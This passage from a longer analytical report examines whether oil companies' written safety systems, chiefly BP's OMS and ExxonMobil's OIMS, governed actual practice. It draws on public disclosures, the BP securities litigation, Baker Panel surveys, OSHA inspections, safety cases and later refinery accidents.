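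### ExxonMobil after the *Exxon Valdez*

The gap at BP was avoidable if a company can turn a written safety system into ordinary practice. The National Commission offered ExxonMobil as an example. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. In response, Exxon introduced the Operations Integrity Management System (OIMS) in 1992. It has 11 elements, including management of change and accident investigation. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the commission that OIMS had become part of everyday work at all levels of the company.

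The commission called ExxonMobil's reported improvements impressive, but the evidence it cited was weak. The company reported a top score from a corporate governance rating firm, no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009, and industry-leading rates of injuries that led to lost working time. The governance score is of little use for judging safety at refineries or wells, and the injury rate measures personal safety. BP made a similar claim, that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, yet the commission criticised BP's approach to safety in the same chapter.

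Michigan Public's *Exxon After Valdez* (2010) offers some better evidence. It quotes an analyst who counted 760 violations at BP's refineries over three years that regulators considered egregious and wilful, and one at Exxon's. The count depends partly on how closely inspectors looked at each company, but the difference is very large. In 2006 Exxon also abandoned Blackbeard, a well in the Gulf, after drilling for more than a year and a half and spending nearly $200 million. According to a company spokesman, the drillers had told managers that they could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If Exxon gave up that much on its drillers' advice, it probably follows its rules on at least some important occasions.

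ExxonMobil also compares well with BP in the commission's list of accidents, though the commission did not make this comparison. The list covers 79 cases between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well in the Gulf. Five appear under BP's name and none under Exxon, Mobil or ExxonMobil. It is hard to say how much of this difference was due to better practice without knowing how many wells each company drilled.

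Exxon's record elsewhere counts against the success story. On 25 September 1998, six years after OIMS began, a vessel fractured at the Longford gas plant in Australia, owned by Exxon's affiliate Esso, causing an explosion and fire that killed two workers and injured eight. A Royal Commission found that Esso had planned a thorough hazard study of the plant for 1995 and budgeted for it every year until 1998, but had never carried it out. The operators did not know that the vessel could become cold enough to turn brittle, and their manual did not cover the failure that chilled it. A similar incident the month before had gone unreported. Yet an external team that assessed Esso in March and April 1998 had concluded that the company was applying OIMS successfully. Longford closely resembles Texas City, and Hopkins compares the two in *Failure to Learn*.

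In 2015 an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of debris that narrowly missed a tank of highly toxic acid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into 2015 Explosion at ExxonMobil Refinery in Torrance* (2017) describes a unit operating without proper procedures or preset safe limits. Staff had repeated an earlier departure from procedure without adequately analysing the hazards, and the refinery had violated ExxonMobil's corporate standards several times before the accident.

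The ExxonMobil case therefore supports only the claim that a detailed, centrally enforced system can govern some expensive decisions, even if it does not govern the work at some of the company's sites.

The US Navy is a better example. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. As of the commission's report in 2011, it had lost no submarines certified under the programme. At the old rate, it would have lost about 16 in that time, though better technology must account for some of the improvement. The programme also gives specialists the authority that BP's process safety staff lacked. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority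 has approved, and a third group enforces compliance. However, the Navy had a narrower task than BP and did not have to make a profit.

### The problem of hindsight

Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from cases studied because they ended in disaster. An investigator who spends two years on a refinery that exploded will find unworkable procedures, false signatures and ignored warnings, but might find nearly as many at a refinery that never has a serious accident.

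Accident reports show what share of refineries with a major explosion had procedures that operators routinely ignored, but not what share of refineries without one did. Suppose the first share were nine in ten. If the second were one in ten, ignored procedures would be an excellent warning sign. If it were eight in ten, finding them would raise the odds of an explosion by only an eighth.

A few comparisons do include sites without a disaster. The Baker Panel surveyed all five of BP's US refineries in 2006, and only Texas City had suffered the explosion. At Texas City, 23% of operators disagreed or tended to disagree that their refinery's culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns, compared with 1% at Cherry Point and 30% at Toledo. Texas City's culture may have been worse before the explosion, since the panel thought it was improving. Still, Toledo shows that a refinery can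 have a poor safety culture for some time without a catastrophe.

According to the CSB, the NSOAF audit of North Sea rigs in 2012 and 2013, which was not prompted by an accident on those rigs, found that companies often measured drilling by speed and efficiency, with little or no mention of well control. Penalties for poor performance, such as too much downtime, were common, and it was unclear how companies kept them from affecting drillers' safety decisions. So the incentives that people blame for Macondo also existed on rigs that did not blow out. They may still make a blowout more likely, but because blowouts are rare even on badly run rigs, these incentives only weakly predict an accident on any particular rig.

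The computer records from Texas City allow a similar comparison within a single unit. Of the 18 start-ups before the fatal one, 17 went outside the limits for level or pressure, and none ended in an explosion. Someone who read those records in 2004 could have correctly concluded that the unit was not being run within its written limits, but could not have known whether the next start-up would kill people.

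## What public documents showed before each accident

Nobody outside BP could have read Texas City's start-up records in 2004. An investor or a neighbour of the refinery had to judge BP's safety from what BP and regulators had made public. Very little was public in early 2005. Much more was available by March 2010, and a careful reader could have worked out that BP's figures were poor evidence about the safety of its wells, but not that one of them was about to blow out.

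### Early 2005

BP had reported on safety to its shareholders for many years and said its injury rate was falling. The most useful outside document was probably HSE's 2003 report on Grangemouth, which showed that GHSER had not prevented the three incidents there. The report also included guidance on preventing major accidents, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) later used in criticising BP's board.

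BP's drilling accidents were public too. Keith Ellison, a federal judge in Texas, later heard a shareholder suit over BP's safety statements and summarised the investors' list of earlier accidents (Ellison, 2012, *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*). The list included two blowouts on one rig in the Gulf in 2002, another in the Gulf in 2003 and one in the Nile delta in 2004. After the first two, the offshore regulator sent a safety alert to every company drilling in the Gulf. BP's lawyers argued that the company's safety lapses had been so well publicised that investors already knew about them.

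From all this, a reader in early 2005 could have concluded that having GHSER did not make a BP site safe, but would have found it much harder to single out Texas City. None of these accidents had happened there, and several involved BP's wells rather than its refineries. The most important evidence, such as the tower's earlier start-ups and the cuts to the training budget, was available only inside the company.

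### March 2010

BP published far more about safety after the Baker Panel reported in January 2007. On the day of the report, its chief executive, John Browne, said at a press conference that "BP gets it". Tony Hayward succeeded him in May 2007 and talked about safety in most of his important presentations to investors.

In his speech to shareholders on 17 April 2008, Hayward called safety BP's "number one priority" and said that over eight years its performance on "the standard industry measure" had improved threefold and was now among the best in the industry. The measure was recordable injury frequency, as he had told investors on a conference call that February. Fifteen months before the speech, the Baker Panel had publicly warned against relying on this measure. On process safety, Hayward reported "good progress" on the panel's recommendations and said BP had begun to introduce OMS across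 all its operations, but he gave no figure for process safety in that passage.

The newest evidence in March 2010 was BP's annual report for 2009. The CSB examined it in the third volume of its Macondo investigation and found only three indicators that BP described as relating to safety:

| Indicator | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury frequency | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Oil spills of one barrel or more | 340 | 335 | 234 |
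| Greenhouse gas emissions | | | Higher than in 2007 and 2008 |

An injury frequency of 0.34 is a good result, but it measures personal safety. The spill count is closer to a measure of process safety, because a spill often means equipment has failed. However, it counts each spill once regardless of size, so the Macondo disaster would have added one to the total.

Hayward also wrote in the annual report that "reported major incidents" in refining and marketing had fallen by 90% since 2005. This figure was of limited use as the missing process safety measure because, as the CSB points out, BP did not say how many incidents there had been, what its target was or how it compared with other companies. The same part of the report did give industry benchmarks for BP's refining profits. A 90% fall could mean a drop from ten incidents to one or from 100 to ten, and the second would leave a much more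 dangerous company. The year 2005 may also be a misleading baseline, since the Texas City explosion happened that year.

BP could have published better measures. The CSB suggests overdue inspections, how often wells had kicks and how long crews took to respond to them. Response times would have been especially relevant to Macondo, where the crew responded slowly to the March kick. BP already collected some safety indicators every quarter for its executives and a board committee, in an internal report called the Orange Book. The CSB thought these indicators had limitations, but BP could easily have published the incident numbers behind its percentages.

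### What counted as a site

The annual report's main evidence about OMS was that 47 of BP's 54 exploration and production sites had moved to it by the end of 2009. Hayward expected every BP operation to follow by the end of 2010.

BP did not define "site" in this passage, but the previous year's annual report contained a clue. Ellison (2013), in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, quotes that report's list of the eight sites that had completed the move to OMS in 2008. The list included Endicott, a single oil field in Alaska, and the Gulf of Mexico. If one field and BP's operations across the whole Gulf each counted as one site, readers could learn almost nothing from the share of sites on OMS about the share of dangerous work that OMS governed.

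A reader could also have compared that annual report with the shorter annual review BP had published eight days earlier. In the review, BP wrote that "the majority of our operations" in a list of places that included the Gulf had completed the move. BP left out that qualification in the annual report. The review's wording is ambiguous, since "the majority" may refer only to the first place on the list, but the difference was still a good reason to ask BP which Gulf operations had not completed the move.

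BP had given the public a completion date for OMS without making clear what counted as complete. In court, its lawyers explained that "site" could mean a strategic performance unit, the company's term for a large business unit. The Gulf unit had adopted OMS in 2008, but some of its operations, including BP's own drilling rig, Thunder Horse, had not. BP's internal tracking documents recorded that all 13 parts of the unit had moved to OMS by the end of 2009, but Hayward testified that he had known in April 2010 that it was not fully in place in the Gulf.

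It was also reasonable to ask whether OMS covered hired rigs, since oil companies were known to use them. Contractors' rigs kept their own safety systems, but BP's annual report described OMS as a "single operating framework for all BP operations", which, taken literally, would include work on the Deepwater Horizon.

### Checking against outside findings

Readers could compare some of BP's claims with what outsiders had found or recommended. Hayward was telling investors that safety had improved, but OSHA's 2009 inspection of Texas City, which was already public, had found hundreds of violations four years after the explosion.

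In 2007, after investigating the Texas City explosion, the CSB recommended that BP appoint a non-executive director with professional experience of refinery operations and process safety. Outsiders needed only a list of BP's directors to check whether it had. By April 2010 BP had not done so, according to the CSB. No independent member of the board's safety committee had a professional background in offshore drilling either. BP had taken other steps, including hiring an outside expert to advise the board for five years and giving the safety committee a larger role. These may have been nearly as useful, and one more director might not have changed anything at Macondo, but shareholders could still have asked why BP had not followed the recommendation.

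The oil spill response plan was public as well. BP had filed its plan for drilling Macondo by March 2009, with a worst-case spill estimate of 162,000 barrels a day. Its regional response plan gave BP's recovery capacity as 491,721 barrels a day. Despite the precise figure, a careful reader would have asked whether anyone had ever recovered oil at anything like that rate.

These examples suggest six questions to ask about any published safety commitment:

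- What does the company count, and do the units differ greatly in size or danger?
- Does the claim cover contractors and hired equipment?
- Does the figure measure injuries to individual workers or the safeguards against major accidents?
- Is there a completion date, and does the company explain what people will be doing differently by then?
- Has anyone tested the claim, and do outside findings agree with it?
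- If nothing changed at the worksites, would the statement become false?

BP would have done reasonably well on the first half of the fourth question because it gave a date, but badly on most of the other questions.

### What the disclosure rules required

Despite the weaknesses in BP's reporting, the CSB found that both BP and Transocean appeared to have met the disclosure requirements of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees what companies tell investors.

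Those rules are mostly general and specifically require very little health and safety data. A company whose shares trade in the United States must disclose "material" information, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It must also add whatever is needed to keep its other statements from misleading people. The SEC's guidance asks companies to discuss the performance indicators that their managers use, including non-financial ones, if these would be material. That could include BP's internal safety indicators, but the company and its lawyers make the initial decision about what is material.

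One of the few specific requirements covers environmental legal proceedings that could lead to penalties of more than $100,000. Even this requirement may have little effect. The CSB cites a legal commentator who put documented non-compliance by American companies as high as 74%.

Better disclosure also turned out to be compatible with a lack of useful figures. In 2012 Ceres, a group that works with investors on environmental risks, rated what the world's ten largest publicly traded oil and gas companies had disclosed about deepwater drilling. It used the annual reports they filed in early 2011, the first after Macondo. According to the CSB, Ceres rated BP "good" in four of five categories:

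- safety and environmental statistics;
- management of drilling risk;
- safety research;
- governance of drilling.

Ceres rated BP "fair" on spill response. No company received an "excellent" rating. Ceres found that even the best reports described policies and actions without giving investors enough numbers to tell whether the policies worked.

The ratings show that a company can be relatively good at describing how it manages risk while outsiders still have no way to check the results. They cannot show how BP would have scored in March 2010, and Ceres thought that BP's disclosure had improved significantly after the blowout.

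### The shareholders' suit

Ellison's two rulings are useful because he had to decide, one by one, which of BP's safety statements were specific enough to be false. Investors, led by public pension funds from New York and Ohio, argued that BP had kept its share price artificially high by exaggerating its progress on safety. By 28 May 2010, BP's shares had lost 48% of their value, or more than $91 billion.

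Under American securities law, the investors had to show that BP had said something false or misleading about an important matter, and that the speaker intended to deceive or was severely reckless. Ellison's rulings do not establish that BP committed fraud, because at this stage he was deciding only which claims could go forward and assumed that the facts alleged by the investors were true.

In February 2012 Ellison dismissed claims based on general statements about commitment and progress. Quoting an earlier case, he called such statements "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable" for a reasonable investor to rely on. He reached a different conclusion about BP's statements that it was making progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations. The panel had published a list of what BP should do, so a court could compare those statements with what BP had done.

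Ellison also allowed the claims about BP's capacity to respond to a spill. According to the investors, about 60,000 barrels a day flowed from the well, and after 49 days BP was recovering only 15,000. BP's lawyers did not dispute at this stage that the figures in its plans were false, but argued that the investors had not shown that the plans were "publicly disseminated". Ellison rejected this argument because the documents had been publicly available.

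The claims about OMS failed in this ruling, partly because of how the investors had argued them. The investors objected that BP used different safety standards in different countries, and Ellison replied that BP had never promised to apply the strictest country's rules everywhere. Another group of investors had pointed out that OMS did not apply to hired rigs in the same way. In a separate ruling on the same day, Ellison accepted that this could make BP's statements misleading, but found that the group had not adequately shown intent.

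The two groups then filed a joint complaint, which Ellison considered in February 2013. These are some of his decisions on the OMS statements:

| Statement | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Inglis, head of exploration and production, September 2007: OMS would provide "a blueprint for safety" | Dismissed | Too general |
| Hayward, April 2008: BP had begun to implement OMS "across all of BP's operations" | Dismissed | Too general |
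| Hayward, February 2009: OMS governed "how every BP project, site, operation and facility is managed" | Allowed | Could mislead investors about hired rigs |
| Annual report for 2008: the Gulf had completed the move to OMS | Allowed | BP's lawyer conceded that it was untrue |
| Inglis, March 2010: OMS was "a single, consistent framework for our operations" | Dismissed | Not enough evidence of intent |
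| Hayward, 15 April 2010: implementation was "80% complete" | Allowed | Could mislead investors about the Gulf |

The 2012 ruling found Hayward's statement in a 2008 speech about progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations actionable, but the 2013 ruling found the part of the same sentence about introducing OMS too vague.

In its defence, BP argued that OMS did apply to hired rigs, as a minimum standard for the contractors' own systems. Ellison took this argument seriously and said the weaknesses in the investors' case might eventually lead to a judgment for Hayward. But he thought a "single" framework sounded much more impressive to investors than a patchwork of contractors' systems that BP considered equivalent.

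BP also pointed out that its public statements matched what managers were telling each other. An internal report in March 2007 had said that OMS would "apply to all operations". This is a reasonable defence against a charge of lying, but it should not have reassured shareholders, because executives could sincerely believe a description of OMS that overstated what was happening on the rigs.

A court's decision to dismiss a claim is also a poor guide to whether the statement was true. The court dismissed the claim about Inglis's March 2010 description of OMS, although it allowed claims about very similar statements by Hayward to proceed. It treated them differently because Inglis had spoken about the scope of OMS less often and less emphatically, so the evidence that he meant to mislead was weaker.

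Under the legal test, a company also takes less risk by claiming "progress" than by claiming that a system governs every site, although the second claim is more useful to someone trying to check it. Ellison even treated BP's assurance to a 2009 conference as a general statement. BP had said, "We document and rigorously follow procedures for safe and effective operating." This was one of BP's most important claims because it was about what people did, but no outsider could have tested it without access to the worksites.

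### Why the earlier investors could not sue as a class

The suit never reached a verdict on the OMS statements for investors as a group. In May 2014 Ellison allowed people who had bought BP shares after the explosion to sue as a class, but not those who had bought before it. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld both decisions in *Ludlow v. BP* in September 2015.

The problem was how to calculate damages. The later buyers claimed that BP had understated how fast oil was flowing from the well. An expert could estimate how much this had inflated the share price and apply the same method to every buyer. The earlier buyers argued that BP had hidden how risky its operations were and that the blowout was the hidden risk coming true, so they wanted compensation for the fall in the share price after it.

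That would make sense for an investor who would never have bought the shares if BP had been honest about the risk, but it would overcompensate one who would have bought them anyway at a slightly lower price. Suppose BP's statements had implied a 1% chance of a catastrophic blowout and the true figure was 2%. A cautious pension fund might not have bought the shares, while many other investors would have accepted the risk. The courts held that telling the two groups apart would require asking each investor separately, which defeats the purpose of a class action.

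BP settled with the later buyers for $175 million in 2016, so the class action ended without a trial on whether BP had misled investors about OMS. The earlier buyers lost on the method of calculating damages, so their defeat does not vindicate BP's safety statements. Their defeat does suggest that shareholder suits only weakly deter exaggerated safety claims, since the buyers who were paid had sued over statements made after the explosion.

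### Would BP's competitors have passed?

Most of the six questions would have raised doubts about other oil companies too. The CSB found that BP's industry peers also did not publish the kind of process safety information missing from BP's annual report. In its annual report for 2009, Transocean announced its "best-ever" recordable incident rate, 0.77, but gave no figures for process safety. Four of its employees died in accidents on its rigs that year. The other large oil companies in the Gulf had spill plans nearly identical to BP's, so asking whether anyone had tested the plan would have led to the same answer.

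A question that raises doubts about every company does not help predict which one will have a blowout, just as ignored procedures are a poor warning sign if safe refineries have them too. Cost-cutting is a similarly poor warning sign. BP openly told investors that it was "rigorously reducing complexity and cost", but most large companies try to reduce costs, and Ellison saw no necessary conflict between cutting costs and putting safety first.

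The questions can also penalise a company for publishing more information. A reader could challenge BP's figure of 47 sites out of 54 because BP had published it. A rival that said only that it cared deeply about safety would have given readers much less to criticise, but that would not be evidence that it was safer. A missing figure should therefore count against a company at least as heavily as a questionable one.

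The questions are more useful for deciding how much to believe a particular claim, even though they raise doubts about the whole industry. A low injury rate was weak evidence about blowout risk at every company that published one, including those that never had a blowout. In March 2010, readers could rightly have concluded that BP had not shown its Gulf wells to be under control, but this alone was no reason to think they were more dangerous than its competitors' wells.

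The comparison with outside findings was the most likely to distinguish BP from other companies. By March 2010 the company had a criminal record for Texas City and Prudhoe Bay, a critical report from the Baker Panel and a new set of OSHA violations. This evidence came mainly from refineries and pipelines, so a reader would have had to assume that BP managed its wells similarly. But it was better evidence than anything in BP's annual report, largely because it came from people who had been inside BP's sites.

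## What inspectors, surveys and monitors found with access

Between 2006 and 2010, several outside groups with access to BP's refineries examined them and learned much that was missing from BP's annual reports. Their methods needed very different amounts of access.

| Method | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce survey, May 2006 | Two weeks, open to about 10,300 employees and contractors | Large differences between BP's five US refineries |
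| Interviews, 2006 | More than 700 people, mostly for an hour or more each | Poor trust between workers and managers at three refineries |
| Technical reviews, February to June 2006 | Five or six consultants for two weeks at each of four refineries | Failures to follow BP's own standards, and one imminent hazard |
| OSHA inspection, May to October 2009 | Six months at Texas City, with legal powers | Hundreds of alleged violations |
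| Independent monitor, from 2007 | Yearly reports to BP's board for at least five years | Milestones met, but much of the work unfinished |

### The workforce survey

The Baker Panel could not find a suitable questionnaire on process safety, so it wrote its own, with 65 statements for workers to agree or disagree with. Workers answered anonymously, and the panel promised not to report figures for groups of fewer than 15. It encouraged workers to take part by showing them a video featuring the head of the main refinery union. Overall, 72% took part, ranging from 65% at Whiting to 76% at Texas City.

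These are the shares of favourable answers among employees whose jobs brought them close to process hazards:

| Statement | Toledo | Texas City | Carson | Whiting | Cherry Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery's culture encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 67% | 72% | 86% | 87% | 95% |
| Workers bother to report minor process incidents and near misses | 56% | 47% | 54% | 62% | 77% |
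| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety | 54% | 56% | 80% | 69% | 83% |

All five refineries belonged to BP and used its company-wide safety system, so nobody could have worked out from the group policies that Cherry Point was so far ahead of Toledo. The two refineries had almost the same response rates, so differences in who replied are unlikely to explain the gap of 28 percentage points.

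The results also showed problems at Cherry Point, the best refinery. There, 82% of operators rejected the idea that process safety came second to production in their work group, but only 39% of contractors did. Cherry Point did worse than the five-refinery average on only three questions, all of them among the four about pressure to work overtime. This suggests that its workers were not just giving the favourable answer every time.

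No other company had used the questionnaire, so the panel could not tell whether BP was worse than its competitors. It also had no earlier results to show whether BP was improving. The panel treated the answers as perceptions rather than facts, which is important because a whole crew can be wrong about a hazard. A survey is good at finding rules that workers know people ignore, but it can't find dangers they don't know about. The board operator at Texas City had thought the tower was safe as long as the level reading stayed in range, so he might well have given a reassuring answer.

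### Interviews and technical reviews

The panel's staff did not put interviewees under oath. They interviewed about 360 hourly workers and contractors without anyone from BP or the union in the room. They also interviewed about 350 refinery managers, supervisors and professionals, and BP's lawyers sat in on the interviews with the most senior of them.

The interviews were most useful for suggesting why the refineries differed. At Carson, managers and workers said that inspectors from state or local agencies might turn up almost every day. Many employees believed that this forced the refinery to operate more safely, and the panel did not dispute it. Many also credited a former plant manager, Mike Hoffman, who had made safety a priority after three serious incidents in 1998. His influence is hard to separate from that of the inspectors.

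The technical reviews were the panel's most direct test of whether safety systems existed only on paper. Its consultants compared each refinery's safety programmes with the law, outside guidance and BP's own standards, then sampled what people were doing. They stopped examining an issue once they had enough evidence to call it a deficiency, so their findings show which kinds of fault existed but not how common they were.

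The consultants found their one imminent hazard at Whiting in March 2006, in the rupture disks on a distillation tower. A rupture disk is a thin plate below a relief valve that bursts when the pressure gets too high. If pressure builds up between the disk and the valve, the disk may not burst until the pressure in the equipment is well above its intended limit. After finding this problem, the consultants read the operators' quarterly logs for the previous two years. In every log, the operators had recorded too much pressure at seven of the eight disks, but nobody had acted on the readings. BP corrected the problem quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

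At Texas City the panel relied mainly on another auditor, whom BP had hired under its 2005 settlement with OSHA. BP had asked the panel to do this to avoid two disruptive reviews at once. The panel agreed on condition that the auditor had full access and that the panel's own consultants could observe.

All of this depended on BP's cooperation, because the panel had no power to demand information. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) announced in 2005 that the panel would get "full and broad access" to information, and it received about 340,000 pages. BP withheld legally privileged documents, some emails, and individual performance contracts, though it provided examples or briefings on the contracts. The panel believed that BP had acted in good faith. BP gave this access only after 15 people had died and the CSB had publicly urged it to commission a review.

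### Why OSHA had missed the problems

OSHA could inspect the refinery by law, without relying on BP's goodwill, and it had found one of the main hazards. In 1992 it issued a citation because a blowdown drum at Texas City, similar to the one involved in the explosion, vented flammable material into the open air. OSHA then dropped the citation, as the CSB noted in its preliminary findings.

The CSB's final report on Texas City criticised OSHA for concentrating its planned inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. This approach helped find sites where many workers fall or get caught in machines, but it directed inspectors away from refineries like BP's, which had low injury rates and serious process hazards. OSHA was relying on much the same measure that had misled BP's managers. It had a thorough type of inspection for process safety, but between 1995 and the explosion it carried out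 only nine planned ones in the industries it was targeting, none at a refinery. It had also visited Texas City after earlier deaths there, but did not recognise the danger of a catastrophe.

Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official, later told The Texas Tribune that the agency had done "surprisingly little at refineries and chemical plants". In June 2007 OSHA began a national programme of process safety inspections at refineries.

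### OSHA's return in 2009

Under the 2005 settlement, BP had until 22 September 2009 to hire an independent auditor, carry out every feasible recommendation and check whether its equipment had adequate pressure relief. OSHA began a comprehensive inspection in May 2009 to see whether BP had complied, and that October it proposed $87.4 million in penalties.

This total included 270 failures to correct faults covered by the settlement and 439 new wilful violations. OSHA calls a violation wilful when an employer intentionally disregards the law or is plainly indifferent to safety. According to PropertyCasualty360's *More Pain at the Pump* (2009), 411 of the new violations concerned relief devices, and the other 28 concerned procedures without operating limits. The missing limits are striking because in 2005 nobody had set an upper limit for the liquid in the tower that overflowed.

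OSHA slightly overcounted the uncorrected faults. The U.S. Department of Labor said each carried a penalty of $7,000 a day for 30 days, or $210,000, which gives $56.7 million for 270 faults. OSHA then found that it had counted 29 of them twice and reduced the penalty to $50.6 million. That corresponds to 241 faults, but the agency continued to cite 270.

OSHA certainly found widespread problems with pressure relief, but the figure of 439 violations is also a poor measure of how likely the refinery was to explode. It counts each device or procedure separately, so one disputed engineering rule can produce many violations. BP contested the citations, and in 2012 it agreed to pay $13 million instead of the $30.7 million OSHA had proposed. The two sides left another 30 citations to be litigated, all about relatively small pressure losses at the inlets of relief valves.

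The uncorrected faults are stronger evidence of a gap between paper and practice, because BP had promised in writing to fix them. In August 2010 it agreed to pay that penalty in full. OSHA (2010) acknowledged in the new agreement that BP had completed about 660 of the actions required by the earlier settlement, including shutting down the unit that had exploded. The refinery's manager, Keith Casey, told Claims Journal (2009) that its efforts were among the most "strenuous and comprehensive" the industry had ever seen. That may have been true, but BP had still not met what OSHA (2010) called "several extremely important terms".

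Outsiders had made similar claims a year earlier. In July 2008, a report commissioned by victims of the blast said that the same widespread violations continued, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Refinery Violations Could Lead to Another Major Accident* (2008). The victims opposed BP's plea deal, so a sceptical reader could have discounted their report, but OSHA's inspection made it much more credible.

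The scope of OSHA's inspections seems to have mattered more than their number in exposing the refinery's problems. OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet* counts 17 inspections there over about four years, during which four more workers died in accidents. One of them died in January 2008 when the top blew off a pressure vessel, and OSHA then issued four serious citations related to process safety. The comprehensive inspection the next year produced hundreds.

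By July 2012, more than seven years after the explosion, OSHA had verified that BP had corrected all the faults left over from the 2005 settlement.

### The independent monitor

The Baker Panel wanted someone to keep monitoring BP after the panel disbanded, and it asked BP's board to report publicly on the company's progress. In May 2007 BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips refining executive, to report to the board every year for at least five years. Wilson had served on the panel, so he knew the refineries and the recommendations.

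Wilson reported that the refineries had met nearly all of their milestones for 2009, yet OSHA found hundreds of violations at Texas City that same year. Both accounts could be accurate, because Wilson was tracking a reform programme and OSHA was checking individual pieces of equipment. Relief valves, for example, can still fall short of a new standard that the refinery finished on schedule.

Unlike a two-week review, a monitor can check whether a company keeps its promises over several years. But the milestones have to describe changes in the work. "Test every relief valve against the new standard by June" is much harder to meet on paper alone than "issue the new standard by June." Wilson monitored only the US refineries, so BP's board had no comparable outsider reporting on the company's wells in the Gulf.

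### Safety cases and the new offshore rule

Offshore regulators had less chance than OSHA of discovering that a safety system existed only on paper. BP's safety system for its wells was voluntary before the Macondo blowout, so inspectors could not penalise the company for failing to follow it.

Britain had taken a different approach after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must write a safety case for each rig or platform, identifying the major accidents that could happen there and showing how they have reduced the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The installation cannot operate until the regulator accepts the case, and inspectors can then check whether the safeguards in it exist and work.

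Requiring a regulator to accept an up-to-date safety case for the rig would have addressed some of the weaknesses at Macondo. A generic assessment left untouched for almost six years, like Transocean's, would have been harder to defend, and inspectors would have had specific claims to test. But the company still writes the case, so a regulator who only reads it will learn little about how the rig is actually run.

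Evidence from the North Sea suggests that safety cases help, but that a company can still have a safety system that exists only on paper. The British platform where a gas line ruptured in 2003 was subject to the safety case rules, yet BP had let its pipes corrode.

The North Sea regulators' audit of 2012 and 2013 is better evidence because no accident prompted it. Years earlier, most of the region had adopted stricter rules than the Gulf's, yet the auditors still found poorly matched safety systems like those on the Deepwater Horizon. They found the mismatch when they visited rigs and asked specifically how the two systems fitted together.

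The United States also tightened its rules after Macondo. In October 2010 the offshore regulator required companies to have a safety and environmental management system, which had been a voluntary industry practice. In 2013 it amended the rule to give workers more power to stop unsafe jobs and to require more independent auditors.

In its 2016 volume on regulation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged the new rule inadequate because it did not require companies to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), or the regulator to review a company's analysis of major hazards before dangerous work began. The regulator's own audits suggested that a culture of "minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf. This is discouraging about the companies, but it also shows that mandatory audits gave the regulator information it lacked before 2010.

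The CSB prefers a system closer to Britain's, but it accepts that no approach is an "undisputed panacea". Inspectors must know enough to challenge a safety case, and the CSB thought the American regulator had too few staff with the right skills. Without such staff, requiring safety cases could simply produce more documents.

### Published process safety indicators

A regulator or company can also publish regular figures on process safety, which outsiders can follow without entering a refinery. The Baker Panel recommended that BP help the industry agree on such figures. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, issued a standard that sorts them into four levels. The top two count leaks and other releases by severity, and companies are expected to publish them. The lower two cover warning signs, such as how often safety systems had to act and how much maintenance is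 overdue, and companies mostly don't publish these.

The unpublished figures are often more useful for detecting a safety system that exists only on paper. Serious releases are rare, so a site can have none for years through luck. When The Texas Tribune asked Barab whether any hard data showed that refineries had become safer since 2005, he replied "Not really" and said that major accidents happen too seldom.

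Overdue inspections are more frequent and easier to interpret. After Texas City, the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, required BP to submit regular reports on overdue equipment inspections, incidents and training. In September 2009, a month before OSHA announced its findings, Claims Journal (2009) reported that checks of pipe thickness were overdue on two of the refinery's units. One of them, a crude distillation unit, accounted for more than half of the refinery's capacity. Pipes that become too thin can burst, so the overdue checks were a specific reason for concern, and the refinery's neighbours could have read about them in the press.

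Even a leading indicator is only as reliable as the records behind it. Because alarm tests at Texas City were falsely signed off, a published figure for completed tests would have looked excellent. Indicators can therefore show skipped work that a company admits to, but finding work falsely recorded as done also takes spot checks.

In 2013 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) closed a recommendation on process safety indicators after BP described its quarterly reports on overdue inspections, progress on OMS and major-accident assessments. The CSB concluded from this information that BP was using the indicators effectively. The CSB had also wanted BP to appoint a refinery expert to its board of directors. In 2016 it accepted BP's alternative, which was to add several directors with relevant backgrounds and have an independent refinery expert advise them (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016).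 These were sensible improvements, but a closed recommendation mainly shows that the recipient has satisfied the CSB, and it is much weaker evidence about daily work at a refinery.

### The Toledo fire of 2022

A 2022 fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, helps show how long the lessons lasted. BP operated the refinery for a joint venture with Husky, another oil company. By then, BP had had 17 years to learn from Texas City and more than a decade to put OMS into practice.

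On 20 September 2022, during a long disturbance at the refinery, naphtha, a light, highly flammable petroleum liquid, overflowed from a tower into the fuel gas system. Two brothers who worked there drained some of it from a drum onto the ground. The vapour ignited and killed them both. The CSB's 2024 report on the fire found that the control room had received more than 3,700 alarms in the preceding 12 hours, far too many for operators to deal with properly. The CSB also criticised the refinery's safeguards against overflow and its failure to learn from earlier incidents.

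At Toledo, as at Texas City, a tower overflowed, flammable liquid entered equipment not designed for it, and the operators did not clearly understand what was happening. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *Investigation Digest* (2025) quotes the Toledo report as listing Texas City among accidents that should be "part of the basic knowledge of everyone" in the chemical industry. By then, the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations.

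The fire shows that closed recommendations and a mature safety system did not prevent a similar failure at a refinery BP ran. This does not mean BP had learned nothing. There was no crowd of contractors in trailers beside the unit this time, and one fire cannot show whether accidents had become rarer.

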